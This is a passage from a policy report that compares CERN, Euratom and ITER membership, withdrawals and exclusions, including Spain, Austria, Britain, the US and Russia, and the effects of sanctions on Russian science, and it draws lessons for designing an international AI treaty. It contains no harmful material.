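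The Council agreed in June 1982 to readmit Spain and gave it six years of reduced contributions, rising from 30% to 83% of the normal amount. If the percentage rose in equal steps, Spain saved about two and a half years' full dues. CERN counts the renewed membership from January 1983, while the Boletín Oficial del Estado has the Convention in force again for Spain from 15 November. CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls the return a "renaissance" for the field in Spain. The government also set up a national particle physics programme, providing the investment that had been missing in the 1960s.

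The terms were sensible for CERN, which gained a paying member, but they were a poor deterrent to leaving. A government considering exit in 1983 could see that Spain had saved 14 years of contributions, kept some of its research going and got a discount on its return. The other members had also reduced Spain's dues repeatedly before it left, so threatening to leave was a fairly good way to get lower dues. An AI treaty could charge a returning state its full share of the hardware bought in its absence, but the members would have to resist waiving the charge when a large contributor wanted to come back.

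Spain paid late again in 1992–93 and 2011–12. In the earlier period, CERN agreed to another temporary reduction, which Spain was to repay within a few years. By November 2012 Spain owed CHF 137 million, roughly 1.6 years' dues at its 2023 contribution of about CHF 85 million a year. That is probably just short of the amount at which a member loses its vote.

### Austria changes its mind

On 7 May 2009 Johannes Hahn, Austria's science minister, proposed leaving CERN after 50 years. After meeting him, CERN (2009) reported that he wanted Austria to leave at the end of 2010, the earliest date Article XII allowed. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) puts the contribution at €16 million a year, while Banks gives €20 million. The contribution was about 2% of CERN's budget and, according to the ministry, 70% of what Austria spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences.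 Hahn meant to spend the money on research grants and on joining five other projects, including a European observatory and an X-ray laser in Hamburg.

Physicists started a petition against the withdrawal. According to Banks (2009), *Austrian physicists protest at CERN pull-out*, it had about 1,500 signatures by 11 May. By 19 May it had more than 32,000. One retired professor estimated that even 20,000 was about a hundred times the number of particle physicists in Austria. Christian Fabjan, head of Austria's Institute of High Energy Physics, warned that the field would fade away in the country within five to ten years. Opponents of the withdrawal pointed out that Austria's contribution to CERN was only about 0.5% of its total science budget, which had just gone up by 15%.

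On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said his party's ministers would not vote to withdraw. The cabinet's decision had to be unanimous, so this ended the plan eleven days after Hahn had announced it.

The scientists' campaign probably mattered a good deal, but Faymann had other reasons to step in, and he spoke of Austria's reputation as a reliable partner. TFW's *Austrian Chancellor Overrules Science Minister* (2009), citing the news service ScienceInsider, adds that CERN was helping Austria build a cancer treatment centre and that relations within the governing coalition played a part. The timing also helped the protesters, because the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's biggest accelerator, was due to restart within months, with a detector that Austrians had helped to build.

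CERN's management did not threaten Austria. It told Hahn only that membership was in his country's interest, and opposition at home kept Austria in. Hahn's ministry had not expected to lose every benefit by leaving, since it hoped to keep sending doctoral students to CERN on scholarships. The Spanish and Austrian governments complained about the cost of membership in much the same way, but Austria had built up 50 years of careers, equipment and public pride, and one party in its cabinet could block an exit. Members of a new AI laboratory would start out closer to Spain's position, with few people at home who depended on it, so its benefits would give them more reason to stay after ten years than after two.

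### How CERN removed Russia

Soviet scientists had worked with CERN since the 1960s, and Russia became an observer to the Council in 1991. A five-year cooperation agreement, in force from December 2019, covered Russian institutes' participation in CERN's experiments. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives written notice about six months before they expire, according to a CERN statement republished by VOAL. Unlike Switzerland's association with EU research, Russia's agreement would have renewed for another five years if CERN's Council had not acted.

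The Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* describes a suspension of transfers of money, materials and staff in both directions. In June the Council said it intended to end its agreement with Russia when it expired. Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, republishing an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, reports that from then on CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian institutes, though existing holders could keep working. The Council took its final vote in December 2023, reportedly with six members abstaining, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, nearly 33 months after the suspension.

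CERN applied the cut-off by institution rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist with a post at a German university could carry on. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) reports that before it took effect, colleagues helped Russian scientists find new affiliations, giving priority to those who could not safely go home or were essential to running the machines. About 90 succeeded. An AFP report in Dawn (2024) put the number who would have to stop at fewer than 500. Many of those living near Geneva lost their visas along with their link to CERN.

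The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Scientists who went back to Russian institutes stayed on the author lists of new papers for a year, as anyone leaving an experiment does. The experiments moved Russian groups' tasks and know-how to other institutes. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, thought this had worked in most cases but acknowledged that science might suffer in some.

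CERN's December 2024 page *Russian Federation* confirms that its relations with Russian institutions had ended, and CERN does not appear to have resumed them since.

### The Dubna exception

Some scientists in Russia could still work with CERN through the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries and has its own agreement with CERN. Before the invasion, about a thousand scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, and several hundred of them belonged to JINR. Critics call the distinction between JINR and Russian institutes artificial. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of the LHC experiments, told Physics Today that nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia.

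According to Meduza, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end the Dubna agreement. The other ten opposed the motion or abstained, which kept the agreement in place because ending it required a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes.

However, this route is open only to scientists already involved in existing joint projects, and CERN and JINR may not start new ones. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute, a large Russian state research centre, narrowed it further by forbidding his staff to use a JINR affiliation to get back into CERN. He called the return of Russia's specialists a "gift". This may have been bravado, but the Russian government let him close its scientists' last way in, so it does not seem to be suffering much from their exclusion.

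The cut-off had little chance of deterring the invasion. CERN had not threatened it beforehand, and access to a physics laboratory could hardly have outweighed what the Russian government hoped to gain from the war. Russia also made no concession during the long delay before the final date. Young physicists, who had no established position to carry elsewhere, lost the most, and they could not change their government's policy. Exclusion from CERN was also only one part of Russia's wider scientific isolation.

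### What CERN lost

Russia had been paying CHF 2.3 million a year towards maintaining and operating the experiments, about 4.5% of the total. It had also promised equipment for the coming upgrade. Mnich valued this at CHF 50 million over several years for the accelerator and experiments together, while AFP reported CHF 40 million for the LHC upgrade. Russian computing centres had also supported all four large LHC experiments. CERN and its partners agreed to cover the missing money, and a spokesman expected no delay to the upgrade.

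CERN kept what Russia had already delivered. One detector contains brass from more than a million Soviet Navy shell casings, which Russia had melted down and machined into parts two decades earlier.

These were small losses for an organisation with a budget of CHF 1,395 million in 2023, which made the decision easier. Losing a major member would cost the others more. In 1969 West Germany, Britain and France together paid about 65% of CERN's contributions, and West Germany alone paid 23%. If West Germany had left, the others would have had to pay about 30% more each to keep the budget the same.

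## Euratom and ITER: shared fuel, shared hardware and the cost of leaving

CERN could manage without Russia, but separation is harder when the partners share a stock of nuclear fuel or a machine with parts from around the world. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, administers the EU's common rules on civil nuclear power, and Britain left it in 2020. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The United States left ITER during the design phase and later rejoined, while Russia has stayed in throughout the war in Ukraine.

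### Who owns the fuel

Euratom owns all special fissile material in civil use in its member states, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, under Article 86 of its founding treaty. Whoever lawfully holds the material may use and consume it without limit as long as they follow the safeguards rules, so a power company can buy fuel and burn it much as an owner would.

The Euratom Supply Agency has first option on nuclear material produced in the Community, and only the agency can conclude supply contracts. In practice, companies usually negotiate their own contracts and the agency signs them. European Commission inspectors check that nobody diverts material from its declared use. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw benefits such as financial or technical assistance, put it under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take the material away. These are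 the small, escalating penalties that Schelling recommended, although they apply to companies rather than states.

Euratom also has a research programme. Article 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) allows the Commission to help fund research and supply nuclear material for it, free or for payment. The programme includes fusion, and Euratom is the EU's member of ITER.

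An AI treaty could treat model weights as Euratom treats plutonium. A joint organisation would own them, and members would have the right to use them. But Britain's exit suggests that legal ownership gives the other members little power over a state that holds the material on its own soil.

### What Britain had to replace

Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it was leaving Euratom along with the EU. It had no serious complaint about Euratom itself, but the government wanted to leave the institutions and court that Euratom shared with the EU. Britain formally withdrew on 31 January 2020 (ITER, 2023), and a transition period kept the old rules in place until the end of that year. This gave Britain three years and nine months to prepare.

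| What Euratom had provided | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of fissile material | Title to British companies' material passed to those companies |
| Safeguards inspections | Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation took them over, and Britain signed new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries | Britain signed its own with the United States, Canada and Australia, updated one with Japan, and made one with Euratom |
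| Fusion research and ITER contracts | No full replacement until a national programme announced in 2023 |

When Britain left Euratom, it had the world's largest stock of civil plutonium, about 140 tonnes, most of it at Sellafield. The EU did not try to make Britain ship its own plutonium abroad or destroy it. Moving that much would have been dangerous and expensive, and because Britain already had nuclear weapons, keeping it was unlikely to create a new nuclear threat. Euratom offers no precedent for the MIRI treaties' requirement that a departing state surrender its large chip clusters within a year.

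The cooperation agreements were more urgent. American law, for example, requires an agreement before companies can export reactor fuel or major reactor components. If Britain had left without replacements, its nuclear industry could have immediately lost important suppliers. But those suppliers also wanted to keep selling, and Britain had the new agreements in place when the transition ended. In terms of the stay condition, the replacement time *T* was no longer than the notice and transition periods combined, so Britain lost very little of this benefit.

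Britain was in a different position over the Joint European Torus (JET), Europe's largest fusion machine, because it was the host. Britain owned the site, at Culham in Oxfordshire, and employed the operators, while the Commission had paid most of the running costs. In March 2019, with Britain's departure approaching, the two sides agreed a contract extension worth at least €100 million to keep JET running until the end of 2020. European scientists went on using it until it closed in December 2023.

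JET was then the only machine that could run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER will use, so the EU had a strong reason to keep working with Britain there, whatever it thought of British demands elsewhere. Britain therefore lost less by leaving Euratom at JET, where it hosted the machine, than in the parts of the programme where its researchers and companies were users.

### Why Britain did not rejoin the fusion programme

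In December 2020, the EU and Britain drafted a protocol under which Britain would have rejoined Euratom's research programme and Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER. The dispute over Northern Ireland then delayed Britain's association. British companies could not compete for ITER contracts in the meantime, and a minister said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero* that any deal must reflect the "lasting impact" of two years of delay.

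In September 2023 Britain rejoined Horizon Europe but chose to stay out of Euratom. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th September 2023* (2023), it did so because the fusion sector preferred direct investment at home. Nuclear Engineering International quotes another reason, that Britain thought its industry's long absence from the programmes "cannot be reversed".

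The UK government planned to spend up to £650 million on fusion by 2027, on top of £126 million announced in November 2022. UKRO's *UK Government Announces Domestic Alternative to Euratom* lists new fuel-cycle facilities, training and international collaboration among the planned uses. Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU's Euratom nuclear programme* reports that the decision would let Britain almost double its fusion research budget.

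Rejoining would probably have cost Britain less than the new programme. *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment* puts Britain's share of the Fusion for Energy budget for 2021 to 2025 at more than €150 million, or roughly £130 million. The new programme could cost five times that, but it would pay for more than ITER, and the money would go to British laboratories and companies. A government deciding whether to leave a joint project may well count domestic spending as a benefit in itself, which makes a costly substitute more attractive.

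Britain still hoped to work on ITER from outside Euratom, but an EU official objected that Britain had taken part through Euratom and should return the same way. A second official ruled out "cherry picking". According to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*, Russia would also have to approve any new formal link between Britain and ITER. Britain's departure from Euratom had therefore given Russia a veto over Britain rejoining ITER outside Euratom.

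In early 2024 Euratom's head of research, Elena Righi, seemingly invited Britain to return, but Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project* reports that the government stood by its decision. In 2025 the government promised £2.5 billion for fusion over five years, partly for a prototype power plant in Nottinghamshire. Britain appears to have stayed outside Euratom since. In September 2026 it turned to the United States, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced agreements on AI, computing and the regulation of fusion. One of these agreements is between Britain's Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026).

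The long exclusion seems to have made rejoining less valuable to Britain. ITER contracts that British companies missed went to others, and the government found another use for its money. Switzerland still wanted to return after a longer absence, so this doesn't always happen. But if the members of an AI treaty shut a state out for years, it might no longer want what they are withholding.

### How ITER divides up a machine

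According to ITER, Europe is responsible for 45.6% of the reactor's construction cost, and the other six members share the rest equally, at about 9.1% each. Members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as components and the rest in cash. Each member has its own agency, which orders the parts from companies and laboratories at home.

China makes all the supports for ITER's magnets and all the feeders that connect them to power and cooling, as well as 65.2% of the superconducting cable for one set of magnets and 7.5% for another (ITER, 2025). Dividing a component between several members costs more than ordering it from one factory, but more members learn how to make it. When only one member makes a part, the others depend entirely on that member for it.

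The founding treaty partly protects against this dependence. Under Annex I of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), a member that builds confidential technology into a part must ensure that ITER has a permanent, free licence to use it for operation, maintenance and repair. A departing member therefore cannot withdraw ITER's right to use the technology in equipment it has already supplied. The licence is much less useful if the part has not arrived and nobody else has a factory that can make it.

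Article 20 also leaves a large gap because it lets members withhold equipment or technology when their own export-control laws forbid the transfer. On a plain reading, a government could change those laws to stop its deliveries while remaining in ITER. An AI treaty that relied on members supplying chips would have the same weakness if it copied this clause.

### The terms for leaving ITER

Before the ITER Agreement came into force in October 2007, signatories applied it provisionally and could leave on 120 days' notice. Once it was in force, no member could give notice for ten years. Since October 2017, Article 26 has allowed withdrawal by "any Party other than the Host Party", which means every member except Euratom. The notice rule is the same as CERN's, so withdrawal takes between one and two years.

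As the host, Euratom is the exception and cannot leave. Otherwise it could wait for the others to deliver their parts, then leave and keep a nearly complete reactor on European soil, a risk that Williamson's theory would predict. An AI treaty could similarly bar the state that hosts a shared data centre from leaving while the others are paying for the machines.

A member that leaves also saves less money than it might hope. Withdrawal "shall not affect the withdrawing Party's contribution to the construction cost", so a member that leaves halfway through construction still owes the parts it has not yet delivered. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it must also pay its agreed share of the decommissioning cost. For the United States that share is 13%, more than its share of construction. A member that leaves before operation begins owes nothing towards decommissioning under the withdrawal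 article, so leaving in the last year of construction costs less than leaving after the reactor starts operating.

These debts would be hard to collect. Members settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and arbitration requires both sides to agree. The other members also need components more than compensation. If a member stopped work on a part that nobody else could make, the others could be legally in the right and still lack the part.

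A departing member would keep its existing licences, including free use of ITER's technology in publicly funded fusion research, but would lose its council seat, its right to send scientists and its claim to later discoveries. In the stay condition, the recoverable share, *r*, is therefore lower for technology that members have already shared than for future experiments. This difference is especially important for ITER because nearly all of its scientific benefit will come after the reactor starts operating.

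### The United States leaves and comes back

The United States withdrew from ITER before any of these rules existed. In 1992 it had joined Russia, Japan and Euratom in a six-year project to design ITER, with design centres in San Diego, Germany and Japan. The agreement did not commit them to building it. The American withdrawal is probably the closest precedent for a leading AI state giving up a joint laboratory.

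By 1998 ITER was expected to cost about $10 billion to build, and no country had offered a site. Congress had cut the American fusion budget by about a third two years earlier, and energy was cheap, so finding a new source did not seem urgent. Some American physicists also doubted that the reactor would work. In 1996 two at the University of Texas calculated that turbulence would cool the plasma so much that the reactor would fall well short of its target. When the other partners extended the design work for three years, Congress refused to pay, and the United States ended its participation by 1999.

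The United States closed the San Diego design centre and lost its say over ITER's design. It kept the technical work the partners had already shared, its own fusion machines and most of its informal contacts with foreign scientists. There was no working reactor to lose access to, so the United States gave up unusually little by leaving when it did.

The other ITER partners went on without the United States. By 2001 they had designed a smaller reactor that would cost about half as much as the original, with a less ambitious scientific goal. American scientists had meanwhile studied a cheaper machine called FIRE, but the government never built it. The scientists' position was getting worse, because the world's main fusion experiment seemed likely to go ahead abroad and they had no equivalent at home.

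American fusion scientists spent two weeks comparing the options in the summer of 2002. A government advisory committee and a National Research Council panel then recommended joining the ITER negotiations, and President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would do so. The lower cost was probably a large part of the reason, as was the growing likelihood that the others would build the reactor anyway. The administration also presented fusion as a future source of clean energy. The final agreement gave the United States the same share of construction as China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia, so there was no visible penalty for its absence.

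The United States left ITER even though it would lose its place, and returned partly because it risked missing out on the finished machine. That risk was believable only because the remaining partners had kept the project going. Exclusion is a weaker incentive in AI, because American companies already have their own frontier models and data centres, while American fusion scientists had no substitute for ITER.

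The United States remained an unreliable partner after it returned to ITER. In the 2008 budget, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for the project. A legislature can withhold most of a country's contribution while the country remains a member in good legal standing.

### Switzerland's indirect membership

Switzerland has taken part in ITER only through Euratom, never as a separate member. Article 21 of the ITER Agreement extended the agreement to Switzerland because the country was fully associated with Euratom's fusion programme. When that association lapsed in 2021, Switzerland lost its part in ITER without the other members having to vote. The 2025 programmes agreement restored its participation from 2026, a year after it regained access to Horizon Europe.

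Britain's companies lost their place in the same way. A country that joins an AI treaty through a regional bloc would face a similar risk, because the bloc's other members could end its access to the shared laboratory on their own if they quarrelled with it. Russia can't be excluded from ITER this way because it signed the ITER Agreement itself.

### Why Russia stayed

The ITER Agreement has no expulsion clause, as a White House spokesperson pointed out in 2022 (Ambrose). When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how the EU could end its reliance on Russia within the project, EU energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen replied that a state can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Treaty law's default rule on material breach would not help much, because invading Ukraine did not breach the ITER Agreement.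 Ending Russia's membership that way would also require every other party to agree, including China and India.

The other members could have stopped cooperating with Russia even without a legal right to expel it, but they needed its parts. Russia built one of ITER's six ring-shaped magnets, which is nine metres wide and weighs 200 tonnes. It left Saint Petersburg by ship in November 2022 (*Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*, 2022). Russia's contributions also include gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, and panels for the reactor's inner wall (ITER, 2026).

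In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, one of ITER's deputy heads, told a conference in Saint Petersburg that no other member supplies what Russia supplies and that work would stop if Russia's deliveries stopped (Век, *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты*, 2026). He may have had reason to flatter his hosts, but European critics of Russia's membership agree that ITER depends on Russia. Teodorescu Måwe (2025), in *Russia's involvement in ITER*, calls that membership deeply problematic but accepts that excluding Russia would endanger the whole project.

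Keeping Russia in ITER also carries risks. According to Science|Business, the EU's auditors have warned that Russia's involvement could cause further delays and higher costs. Sanctions can hold up a shipment even when both sides want it to arrive, and the Russian government could decide to withhold one.

Russia had its own reasons to stay. It could have given notice of withdrawal at any time since 2017, but it would still have owed its share of construction. It does most of that work at home, where it has built a factory in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductors a year. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who has led Russia's ITER agency, told TASS that a country that left on its own would isolate its researchers from the rest of the scientific world. The loss would be greater for Russia after 2022, because ITER was one of the few major Western-based projects still open to its institutes.

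Russia has since strengthened its position at ITER. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) reports that ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in June 2026 on research, training and information exchange. In December the institute's head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said that Russians would take several management posts at ITER (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位*, 2026). He evidently values Russia's role at ITER more than a return to CERN.

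### Users and suppliers

If the members of an AI treaty cut off a state that only uses the shared cluster, they lose its dues, but the cluster keeps running. If the departing member makes a component the cluster needs, the others may lose the use of much more than that member contributed. For example, Russia's 9.1% share of ITER's budget of around €35–40 billion would be worth roughly €3.2–3.6 billion, but without Russia's parts the rest of the investment could stand idle for years.

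An indispensable supplier can therefore break other rules with less fear of being cut off. It also has less reason to fear being expelled unfairly, which may make it more willing to join. ITER's members are all suppliers to some degree, so each holds something the rest want. This resembles Raub's reciprocal hostages. The arrangement has kept the project together through a war, but it has not changed Russia's behaviour outside the project.

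The supplier's power also depends on timing. Once Russia has delivered its last component and the others know how to maintain it, they will need Russia less. A shared cluster needs new chips every few years, so a country that makes essential chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands, would keep its power much longer than a country that contributed a magnet to ITER.

Members of an AI treaty could reduce this dependence by keeping spare parts, paying for a second supplier, or requiring each supplier to license its designs for production elsewhere. They would need to act before a dispute began, because establishing a second supplier of advanced chipmaking machines could take many years. They would also have to persuade the first supplier to accept a rule that made that supplier easier to remove.

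## What being cut off did to Russian science after 2022

Russia kept its place in ITER after it invaded Ukraine, but lost most of its other official research ties with the West within about six months. Orlova (2026) sets out the sequence in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*. In March 2022 the European Commission suspended research cooperation, and in April the EU ended the participation of Russian state bodies in its research projects. Germany switched off its telescope on a joint Russian-German space observatory. In June the White House told federal agencies to halt cooperation with Russian state research institutes, and in August the US Treasury sanctioned two leading technical universities, Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. By April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organisations were on at least one Western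 sanctions list.

Russia's case gives some idea of how much a large scientific country loses when its partners withdraw, and whether its government then changes its policy, although Russia had not left a treaty.

### Why the fall in papers is hard to interpret

In *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tracked Russian articles monthly from January 2022 in Web of Science, a database of mostly international journals. Output fell sharply after several years of growth, but the share of articles with a foreign co-author stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the decline had more to do with conditions inside Russia, such as repression and emigration, than with foreigners ceasing to work with Russian colleagues. Russian output in 30 of the country's own journals also fell by 25% between 2022 and 2023, a drop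 that Western editors are very unlikely to have caused.

A stable share of papers with foreign co-authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of these papers can still fall. If Russia publishes 100 papers one year, 32 of them with foreigners, and 75 the next, 24 of them with foreigners, the share is 32% in both years, but the number of joint papers has fallen by a quarter. Losing foreign equipment could also reduce the work Russians do on their own.

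At about the same time, the Russian government stopped counting papers in the Web of Science and Scopus databases when it evaluated researchers and institutes, according to ZN.UA's *Free fall of Russian science*. Russian scientists then had less reason to publish in the journals those databases cover. An earlier government programme had encouraged universities to publish in them, which helps explain the growth before 2022. Conference papers fell even more steeply than articles. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to visa and payment problems, along with a newer funding programme that counts only journal articles.

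Database coverage also distorts counts of Russian papers. Web of Science seems to index a large batch of Russian journals every December. Pleiades, which publishes English editions of the Russian Academy of Sciences' journals with Springer Nature, is ending that partnership by the end of 2026. The number of indexed papers could therefore drop again even if Russian scientists do as much research as before.

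Papers often take a year or more to appear, so most articles published in 2022 reported work done before the invasion. The fall began so quickly that it was probably due more to changes in where Russians sent their papers, and whether they sent them at all, than to experiments they could no longer do. Damage from missing equipment would show up later, and most of the data end in 2023 or 2024.

Comparing fields within Russia avoids some of these problems, since the war and the new evaluation rules affected all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared particle physics, which depends on huge foreign machines, with soil science, astronomy and pure mathematics. Only particle physics clearly lost foreign collaboration. Russia had always ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries publishing most with CERN, but it fell to eighth in 2022 and sixteenth in 2023, while its agreement with the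 laboratory was still in force. Its astronomy papers with NASA generally kept increasing, while its particle physics papers with the US Department of Energy dropped steeply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Russia was hard to replace in space but easy to replace in particle physics.

Citations can also help separate the causes. In a study of citations to Russian papers after February 2022, Sánchez Bachiller separates citing papers with at least one Russian-affiliated author from all others. If only foreigners cite Russian work less, they may be avoiding it, but if Russians also cite it less, the work has probably become less useful or there is less of it to cite.

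### Journals and equipment

About 15 large publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, stopped selling to Russian research organisations in March 2022, and Web of Science disconnected them in May. Orlova repeats an estimate by the Russian Academy of Sciences that the country lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific output. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful. The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024) attributed it to the science ministry and applied it to all "work-related information", while a later version of the article mentioned only "most foreign databases". The figure also describes only what institutes can subscribe to. Scientists can read much more than that, including open-access articles and drafts posted online, and Orlova notes that China gives Russian researchers access to international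 databases.

Equipment is harder to share. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) compared Russian imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods and found that the sanctioned ones fell by 55% after the war began. That figure covers all sanctioned goods, from machine parts to electronics, so imports of laboratory equipment may have fallen by more or less. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2023) predicted that the lack of new equipment would force whole fields to close within a few years.

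Orlova finds that, as of September 2026, isolation had not weakened Russia's natural sciences or technology. Orlova runs a Russian science outlet that is sharply critical of the government, so this is not official optimism. But much of the evidence is new agreements and joint programmes, which show what universities intend to do rather than how good the research is. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding 2026) used OpenAlex, an open index of publications, and found that scientists who stayed in Russia were publishing less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science. Ding blames sanctions but does not test that explanation separately, and the data stop in 2023.

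The social sciences and humanities were harmed more, because they depended on foreign contacts that the state did little to replace. By 2023–2024, leading universities had closed or suspended more than 90% of their dual-degree programmes with Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations.

CISRus' *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024) reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of scientists said that breaking ties had an insignificant effect on them. Productive scientists who worked on international projects probably lost the most, and an average over all researchers hides this.

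### Fewer Western co-authors, more Chinese ones

In 2021, 10.1% of Russia's research output had an American co-author and 10% a German one. Times Higher Education's *Russian research 'increasingly isolated' amid Ukraine war* (2024) reports that these shares later fell to 6.7% and 5.4%. Since total output was also falling, the number of joint papers must have fallen by a larger percentage than the shares did.

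Part of this decline would have happened anyway. Among scientists who stayed in Russia, Ding finds that Western and Northern Europe's share of international collaborations fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. It then fell 2.5 points a year, to 30.0% in 2023. Had the earlier trend continued, the share would have been about 33.6% in 2023, 3.6 points higher than it was. The study had no comparison country, and Ding warns against treating the results as definitive causal effects.

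Other studies find very little change. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that collaboration with Russia was largely stable between 2021 and 2024 in nine of the EU's older member states. The main exception was physics and astronomy, where the collaboration rate on papers involving several countries fell from 16.9% to 14.8%. The estimates are imprecise because the nine countries differed a good deal.

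Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure collaboration. Several, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, use an index of relative intensity, which compares how much two countries work together with the amount expected from their collaboration with everyone else. If every country halved its joint papers with Russia, the index would hardly move, because no partner would have pulled back more than the others. The index is useful for identifying which countries have pulled back faster than the rest, but it is a poor measure of total loss.

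OpenAlex data show that Western countries did not act as a bloc. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026), which compares OpenAlex with Scopus, separates the older EU members from the 13 that have joined since 2004. In OpenAlex, two-country collaboration with Russia declined for the older members but rose to twice the expected level for the newer ones, and both trends continued after 2022.

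China is now Russia's main scientific partner. Orlova puts China's share of Russia's joint publications in Scopus at 22% by 2026. Moscow State University has signed more than 80 joint project agreements with Chinese partners since the war began. Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022. By 2026 it had more than 15 direct agreements with Chinese universities and research centres, and it works with some of them on AI and quantum technology. China also sells Russia equipment and lets its scientists use Chinese facilities.

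But the shift is smaller than it looks from the 22%. Collaboration with China was static in 2024, according to Times Higher Education, so China came first largely because collaboration with the Americans and Germans fell. Ding also finds that the turn east began well before the war, with East and South-East Asia's share rising from 5.5% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023. India was growing as a partner too, though much of the cooperation Orlova lists is teaching, including about 30,000 Indian students in Russia by July 2025.

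Russia's replacement time, *T* in the stay condition, was short where China could offer similar equipment or money. It was long for access to a machine like CERN's collider, which China does not have, and for research on Russian society that needed Western funding and open debate.

### How many researchers left

*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) tracks the country that researchers most often gave as their affiliation in Scopus. Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, with physics, computer science and mathematics among the fields hit hardest. As a rough estimate, losing 0.8% a year of the 440,000 or so published researchers that Subbotin and Aref's *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) gives for 2010–2019 would mean about 3,500 people a year, or 10,500 over three years.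 The true figure is probably lower, because fewer than 440,000 are active at any one time. Orlova cites estimates of 6,000 to 10,000.

Ding counts more than 5,500 departures in 2023 alone, but this figure is hard to use because Ding's written definition of a departed scholar excludes anyone with a Russian affiliation on a paper from 2014 onwards. That would leave out a physicist who published from Moscow in 2020 and moved to Berlin in 2022, the kind of person the study is meant to count. Ding also reports that departures jumped in 2022 and then accelerated, but the model estimates both the jump and the new trend from two yearly figures, so the acceleration is a single year's change.

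The national loss of 0.8% a year was modest but very uneven. Orlova says about 30% of staff in some laboratories at top universities changed their affiliation. Foreign scholars also left. Their share of scholars working in Russia fell from 7% in 2021 to 2% in 2023, according to an analysis of researchers' online profiles by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, reported in The Moscow Times (2024).

Lost research access explains only some of this emigration. Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing* describes a survey in which those who had left mostly cited a "difficult psychological situation", followed by the threat of political persecution. Technological barriers to their work ranked lower. Lovakov finds no significant increase in moves to China or India. Russian scientists now write more papers with Chinese colleagues, but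 those who emigrate still mostly choose Germany, the United States and Switzerland.

### The boycott of German scientists after 1918

The First World War provides much cleaner evidence of how losing access to foreign research harms science. The war split scientists into two camps, the Allies (Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Afterward, Allied scientists founded an International Research Council that kept their former enemies out of scientific associations and conferences until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the separation partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals.

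| Year | Delay before a German chemistry journal reached Harvard | International conferences that barred Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 26 days | No boycott yet |
| 1917 | About 500 days | Hardly any conferences took place |
| 1919 | Nearly 150 days | All |
| 1921 | About 100 days | About 60% |
| 1927 | Close to the pre-war delay | Fewer than 15% |

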